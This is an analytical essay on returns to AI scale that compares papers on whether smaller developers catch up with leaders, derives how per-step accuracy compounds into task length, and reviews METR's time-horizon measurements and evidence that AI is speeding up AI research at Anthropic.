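Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, while Majumdar's theorem concerns the tasks a system solves. A fitted loss curve does not show how many more tasks a model will complete after a given drop in loss. Two papers from 2025 start from diminishing returns in prediction but draw opposite conclusions. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect developers with small budgets to almost catch up with the largest ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small improvements in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible, so continued scaling may be worth its cost.

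### A lead that grows and then shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. One spends the same amount every year, while the other, the leader, multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from hardware that becomes 1.4 times cheaper per operation each year, and from better algorithms that make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold for the leader. The curve L = 1070·C^−0.155 + 1.7 then gives these reducible losses:

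| Year | Fixed budget | Leader | Gap | Leader's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | $3,600 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | $67,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | $340 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | $114 trillion |

The leader pulls ahead at first, but soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the other developer's loss keeps falling. The gap peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. If g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and spending, and α is the exponent of the loss curve, this happens after

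t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i) years.

With the numbers above, t = 0.659/0.197, or about 3.3 years. This result depends most on the exponent. The refitted value of 0.178 gives 2.9 years, and Kaplan and colleagues' older value of 0.057 gives 9.1 years (Gundlach and colleagues say about 10).

The growth rate of spending has much less effect on when the peak comes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those figures cover more than training, but putting 4 or 3 into the formula still gives a peak after 3.3 or 3.5 years, respectively.

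Year 0 is the year when the fixed budget was enough to train a leading model (2017 for a budget of $1,000). The last row of the table is unrealistic, since $114 trillion is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The gap would also close if the leader stopped raising its spending earlier, because both losses would still approach the same floor.

A small gap in loss can still be easy to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who knows the probabilities both models assign, needs to tell which one predicts better. For 95% confidence, the observer needs about 2.65 divided by the gap, in tokens. That is 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 in year 10 and about 220 in year 20, or less than a page.

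### Why test scores follow an S-shaped curve

To connect loss with ability, Gundlach and colleagues estimated models' losses from their size and training data, then compared those losses with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. An S-shaped curve fitted the relationship. As loss falls, scores barely improve at first, then rise quickly, then level off. The leader's advantage on MMLU is therefore small at first, then large, then small again.

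Fogelson and colleagues give a possible reason for the S shape. Suppose an answer is T tokens long, every token must be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability e^−L, where L is now the reducible loss. The whole answer is then right with probability e^(−LT). At a reducible loss of 0.24, a model gets 9% of ten-token answers right. Successive tenfold increases in compute raise this to 19%, 31%, 44%, 56%, 67% and 75%. The gains grow until accuracy passes about 37% and then shrink, although each increase removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

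This can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The ability to multiply may seem to emerge at a certain model size even if accuracy on each digit has improved only gradually.

The derivation uses the average loss over all text, which may differ from the loss on the few tokens that decide an answer. It therefore explains the general shape of the curve but can't predict the score on a particular test.

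Gundlach and colleagues also considered tasks that require two or five correct MMLU answers. On these tasks, the leader's advantage lasts longer but peaks lower. The peak is lower partly because their fitted curve levels off at 80% accuracy, so no model could complete more than 0.8^5, or 33%, of the five-answer tasks.

### Evidence on the gap

The paper's check of its prediction had mixed results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the scores of the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly approached those of the best models at any price. But price measures the cost of running a model, which falls much faster than the cost of training one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a fixed budget can run a model about nine times larger each year. Training a model nine times larger normally takes about 81 times the compute, so the largest model that a fixed budget can run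 soon matches the size of the leading model.

Gundlach and colleagues had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute. The gap between small models and the best ones appeared constant or growing. They point out that their theory predicts the gap will peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, so a gap that had not yet closed does not contradict it. However, the largest gap in the data came in 2023–2024, which the theory did not predict.

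More recent evidence comes from LM Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the top-ranked model's lead shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the top model rose 2.4-fold.

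Arena ratings have no maximum, so a ceiling on the scale cannot explain this convergence. But voters may find it hard to choose between two models that both handle everyday requests well, even if one is much better at difficult work. Developers' budgets were also not fixed, and some of those catching up may have been spending much more. The result therefore shows that competition has become closer, but not that a small budget is enough to catch up.

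Leading commercial models still scored well above open ones, which anyone can download, on a test of quantum programming. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) reports averages of 75.3% for the commercial models and 49.3% for the open ones. The best commercial model scored 83.1%, and the best open model scored 68.0%. We can't tell from one set of scores whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Gundlach and colleagues' formal model assumes that every developer trains AI to predict the same body of human text, and that the abilities left to learn become narrower and rarer. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text written by AI models) change what a model learns, so Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the gap would close if developers used them. They also expect that small differences could continue to matter in competitive settings, where an opponent looks for situations the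 other side has not mastered.

### Why small improvements can make tasks much longer

Sinha and colleagues consider a task made up of many steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The length at which the success rate falls to s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
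|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so about doubles the 50% length, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error. When errors are rare, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. For it to double from one step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. On a test of single steps, this progress would appear to be slowing down, because each doubling adds fewer percentage points than the last.

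To measure how long models can sustain a task, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and did not let any of them reason before answering.

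All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet larger models lasted for many more turns. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from size were diminishing, but with at most four sizes per family, they did not fit a scaling law. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference. In another experiment, models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add up more than a few numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, managed over 100. The leading reasoning models of 2025 reached these lengths with at least 80% accuracy:

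| Model | Steps | Error rate per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

If the formula applies, these three models' single-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, although GPT-5 can handle lists 18 times as long as Gemini can. In a separate test with a Gemma3 model, taking a majority vote among many quick answers helped much less than reasoning, even when both used the same number of tokens.

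### Testing whether steps are independent

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but it did not in the running-sum experiment. If a model is right on 99% of turns, its success rate should fall to 50% after 69 turns, but Qwen3-32B's fell that far in fewer than 15. A fall to 50% at 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Accuracy on the first turn is also a poor guide to accuracy on later turns, because the total is still zero and the model doesn't have to add anything.

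Sinha and colleagues found two reasons why accuracy fell. They rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse than on the first turn, so the length of the conversation lowered accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a pattern of mistakes.

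Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 if the earlier answers were correct, but wrong earlier answers still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting models to check their previous answers did not reliably help.

The formula can still hold despite self-conditioning, because it counts a task as failed after one mistake. It therefore depends only on how likely the next mistake is when everything so far has been correct, and self-conditioning begins only after a mistake. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which a model could detect an error and recover. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs on three more realistic tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

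The effect of length is more serious for the formula, because it makes the first mistake more likely as the task goes on. If the chance of an error at each step rises in proportion to the number of steps already completed, halving every error rate makes the achievable task about 1.4 times as long instead of twice as long. The achievable length can still grow without limit as error rates fall, but more slowly.

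Other studies also find that accuracy falls during long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered, so part of the decline happened after the task had gone wrong.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds that steps a model can do in isolation become harder inside a longer task. It also examines success rates on tasks of different lengths, which alone do not show whether errors become more likely during a task or longer tasks contain harder steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

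### How one curve supports both conclusions

If the error rate per step falls as C^−a, where C is compute, the 50% task length grows as C^a. The next table uses a = 0.155, the exponent for reducible loss, and starts from an error rate of 1% per step.

| Compute | Error per step | 100-step tasks completed | 50% task length | Steps added per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 37% | 69 | – |
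| 10 | 0.70% | 50% | 99 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.49% | 61% | 141 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.34% | 71% | 202 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 79% | 289 | 0.0096 |

Success on 100-step tasks rises by 13, 12, 10 and then 8 points, so the per-doubling claim holds over this range. It is false for task length, which rises by 30, 42, 61 and then 87 steps. Each doubling of compute makes the achievable task 11% longer, without limit, and making the task twice as long takes about 90 times the compute. The per-unit claim holds for both measures, because C^a grows more slowly than C whenever a is below 1.

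All of this is consistent with Majumdar's theorem. If tasks average ten steps and errors are rare, the share of tasks that fail is roughly ten times the error rate per step. That share therefore shrinks as C^−a, and gains in coverage tend to zero. The length of tasks a model can complete can still grow without limit, because very long tasks make up only a small part of the task distribution.

The same reasoning explains why the two papers disagree. If step errors are proportional to reducible loss, the leader in the first table can complete tasks about 7 times as long as the other developer's in year 10 and about 50 times as long in year 20, while the gap in loss falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

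Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the Meek Models paper, generalized this. If a score never falls as compute grows and cannot exceed some maximum, the gap between the two developers always closes, because both approach the same limit. For scores with no maximum that grow in a regular way, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C. Squaring the compute adds only 0.69 to log log C. Any positive power of C grows much faster, so a gap in task length keeps widening.

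Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with AI assistants. One checks the assistant's code every few hours, wants it to be correct, and will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep benefiting from the expensive model. Similarly, the strongest chess programs may continue to improve against each other, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

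The calculation depends on the error per step continuing to fall as a power law. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tested this with small models that work through problems by generating a series of images. On text tasks, the error per step fell as N^−0.36, where N is the number of parameters, so halving it took about seven times as many parameters. A curve fitted to models with up to 130 million parameters predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2%. On a curve-tracing task, the exponent was 0.34 and the prediction was off by 8%.

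For larger models, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared training compute with time horizon, METR's measure of task length in human working time, across different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A single power law fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude in compute, but the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because all the Llama models were trained on the same text, so their data did not grow with their size. Most of the horizons were also estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

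The conclusion would change if scale could not reduce the error rate below some minimum. If that minimum were one step in 1,000, the 50% task length could never exceed 693 steps, and the leader's advantage would eventually disappear on this measure too. Much of the floor in the loss curve comes from the many reasonable ways to continue a text, and choosing a different wording is not a mistake, so the floor does not show that such a minimum exists. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found no model with perfect accuracy per step on any non-trivial task, but the remaining errors may still disappear with scale.

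### What became of a forecast from 2023

Lohn's report contains a forecast based on the same kind of extrapolation. It used OpenAI's results for models of different sizes on 23 programming problems and assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the report in December 2023. The summary by CSET gives these rounded pass rates:

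| Training budget | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% |
| $100 million | 75% |
| $1 billion | 80% |
| $1 trillion | 90% |

The record was already higher than the last of these figures when the report appeared. On the full set of problems, GPT-4 scored 67%, while a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming reached 94.4%. Adapting the same model had therefore removed more than 80% of the failures. Lohn calculated that reaching 94.4% by scaling alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars, and concluded that ingenuity could outperform large investments.

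The quadrillion-dollar figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Lohn's unrounded pass rates for the two smallest budgets are 64% and 74%. If the negative logarithm of the pass rate followed a simple power law through those two points, the pass rate would reach 94.4% at about $1.6 trillion. The record also came from the full set of problems, while the forecast used only 23 of them.

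Nobody has tested the trillion-dollar prediction. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. Lohn had also seen signs that diminishing returns were making companies reluctant to spend more. But by that estimate, Anthropic's spending has grown about 90-fold since 2023, when it was $433 million.

Even if the forecast for scaling alone was right, the value of the improvement depends on the length of the task. If failures are independent, a model that passes 75% of the time has an even chance of writing about 2.4 programs in a row without a failure. At 90%, this rises to 6.6 programs. Multiplying the compute budget C by 10,000 makes the task that the model has an even chance of completing 2.7 times as long, or growth of about C^0.11. For a project that needs six working programs, the chance of success would rise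 from 18% to 53%.

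## Capability growth over time and what it says about returns to scale

If the error rate per step falls as a power of compute, the length of task a model can complete also grows as a power of compute. METR, a research non-profit, has estimated task lengths for models released since 2019 and finds that they double every few months, far faster than the loss curve implies. But METR plots task length against release date, and newer models have better algorithms and training as well as more compute, so the trend does not show that returns to scale have stopped falling.

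### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement and that METR used an expert's estimate for those.

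Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve for its probability of success,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

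The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

### Doubling times in 2025 and 2026

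*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with 50% success. It estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. At 80% success, that model's horizon was only about a fifth as long. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

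In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new suite, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours.

| Published | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months |
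| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | recent leading models | about 3.6 months |

Part of the change in January came from the switch to a new task suite. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

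By May 2026, the best models succeeded on so much of the suite that METR described any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

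Growth was faster than in the original paper, but the update does not show that it was still accelerating, since the January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was even shorter. The newest horizons are also less reliable, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

### Work that is hard to check

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There were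 too few judgment tasks to estimate a rate of improvement.

Epoch AI found a similar limit when it studied whether progress had sped up. It detected acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, on which models have no external tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

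Results from ordinary work are also less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the time horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

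The comparison has weaknesses. The longer estimates come from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the internal horizon even as the models improved. But a gap of this size makes it unsafe to assume that a horizon measured on METR's tasks applies to work in general.

### How robust the trend is

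METR's formula treats equal ratios of human time as equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs by fitting a flexible curve for how difficulty depends on human time, which they estimated together with each AI's ability. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than to increase task length by the same ratio at greater lengths.

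Nguyen and Fithian's method did better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, on all twelve measures they used. It changed some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes by more than METR's margins of error. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, the points nearly matched METR's original chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. A horizon that keeps doubling therefore looks like estimated ability that rises by the same amount each year.

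They also warn that the relationship may change again beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in that suite. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly without much improvement in ability, and a steep one would slow their growth.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats them. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same.

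An error that varies with task length would affect the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the measured times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Estimates for individual models depend heavily on a few tasks. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 12 hours, but this drops to about seven if the analysis leaves out public tasks. If the model had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate would fall to nine hours, because the extra successes would let the fitted curve drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

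*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several kinds of growth curve fit the data about equally well. A February 2026 paper fitted one of the alternatives, an S-curve that levels off. METR regards such fits as unreliable because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Later results are evidence against growth levelling off early. The usual symmetric S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so it can at most double after that. If growth had passed its steepest point with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours, no later model could have exceeded 11 hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, the same month, and by November the best models had reached about a working week. An S-curve that levels off later could still fit.

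### Why the loss exponent does not predict the growth

A doubling time of 3.6 months means about 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly a tenfold rise. Suppose that horizon grew as C^0.155, as it would if the error rate per step fell in proportion to reducible loss. A tenfold rise in horizon would then take 10^(1/0.155), or about 3 million times as much compute. The slower doubling times also require implausible growth:

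| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in horizon per year | Growth in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 260,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 3,000,000-fold |

In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.155, the horizon would then grow only 1.5-fold a year, doubling about every 20 months. The simple derivation of task length from the loss exponent therefore fails.

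One reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at the few steps that determine whether a task succeeds, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model can also recover from mistakes it detects, which the step formula does not allow for.

The formula also predicts the wrong ratio between horizons. If every minute of human work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the March 2025 paper it was about a fifth, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was roughly a tenth. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian report that in METR's data, an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's fitted curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent.

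The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps it has. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for an AI. METR excludes tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task. The running sums that Sinha and colleagues used are much closer to the formula's definition of length.

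The failure of this chain does not tell us the true exponent. If horizon grows as C^a, the growth recorded over a year depends on both a and the growth in C, and METR's chart shows only the combined result. The exponent needed to explain a tenfold rise depends on what we count as compute:

| What counts as compute | Growth per year | Exponent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and spending | 5-fold | 1.4 |
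| With algorithms that improve 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 0.9 |
| With algorithms that improve 20-fold | 100-fold | 0.5 |

The first two rows use the growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues. Their 2.8-fold figure describes progress at predicting text, and algorithms for long tasks may have improved faster, so the last row shows what a much higher rate would imply. The per-unit claim would be true with an exponent of 0.9 or 0.5 but false with 1.4, because each added unit of compute would then lengthen tasks by more than the one before. The per-doubling claim is false in all three rows, as it is with the exponent of 0.155.

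To isolate the effect of scale, researchers need models that differ in compute but share training methods. Whitfill and colleagues came closer to this with their power law for Llama and Qwen models of different sizes.

### How returns can fall while growth speeds up

Growth over time can accelerate even if each improvement helps less than the one before. The computer scientist Ed Felten illustrated this with a toy model in which an AI improves itself at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. If I is its intelligence, then

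dI/dT = log I.

Raising intelligence I from 10 to 100 doubles the speed of improvement, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the speed by only half. Each added unit of intelligence speeds up improvement by less than the last. But the speed keeps rising, and over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T·log T, which is faster than linear.

Growth in this model is also much slower than exponential. With natural logarithms, intelligence takes about 3.7 units of time to double from a starting value of 10, about 20 from 100 and about 137 from 1,000. If time horizon were the measure of intelligence, the model would be inconsistent with METR's record, in which horizons have not taken longer and longer to double. If the measure were instead the logarithm of the horizon, the model would predict that horizons double faster and faster.

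Forethought's condition from March 2025 concerns the doubling time when AI systems take over AI software research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But if AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the software's effectiveness, each doubling also makes the research twice as fast.

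| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |

Returns to research fall in every row, because each doubling takes more work than the last. But progress slows only if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

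The acceleration cannot continue forever. If r stayed at 2 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. Instead, r would have to drop as software approached the limits of the hardware. The condition therefore determines whether progress speeds up for a time, and it can hold even if gains eventually vanish.

The time horizon could also accelerate because of how METR defines it. METR (2026) notes a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. If an AI had a better than even chance at tasks of every length, its success curve would never fall to 50%. To become infinite, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, even if the AI's ability rose steadily and its gains in coverage shrank throughout.

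### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on Anthropic's internal data and gave evidence that AI was already speeding up the company's AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

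EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on AECI, an index of benchmark scores. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which they translate into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI alone.

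Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers one company and relies partly on benchmark scores, which can rise faster than performance on open-ended work, as the judgment tasks show. "Twice as fast" also depends on the index, because a point gained at the top may represent more or less real improvement than a point gained lower down.

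A small experiment gives more direct evidence that better models speed up research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, so other kinds of research may benefit less.

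According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. These are returns to research effort, which can stay high even if each added unit of training compute brings less than the last. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress sped up even though compute growth did not. The faster progress is therefore not evidence that compute by itself had become more productive.

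Davidson separates the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the report is strong evidence for the first stage, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in useful labour.

The evidence on the second stage is weaker. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. If a shortage of compute had already severely constrained research, extra labour would have made little difference, so Davidson considers the strongest claims of a compute bottleneck refuted. The constraint could still become serious once labour has grown much further relative to compute. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers could not discover or use them without more compute.

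For the third stage, Davidson sees only slight evidence that effort produces more progress than he had thought. Reinforcement learning made improvements easier to find, so some of the recent progress came from that rather than from more effort. He thinks it "still could go either way" whether fully automated research would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Even if it would not, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.
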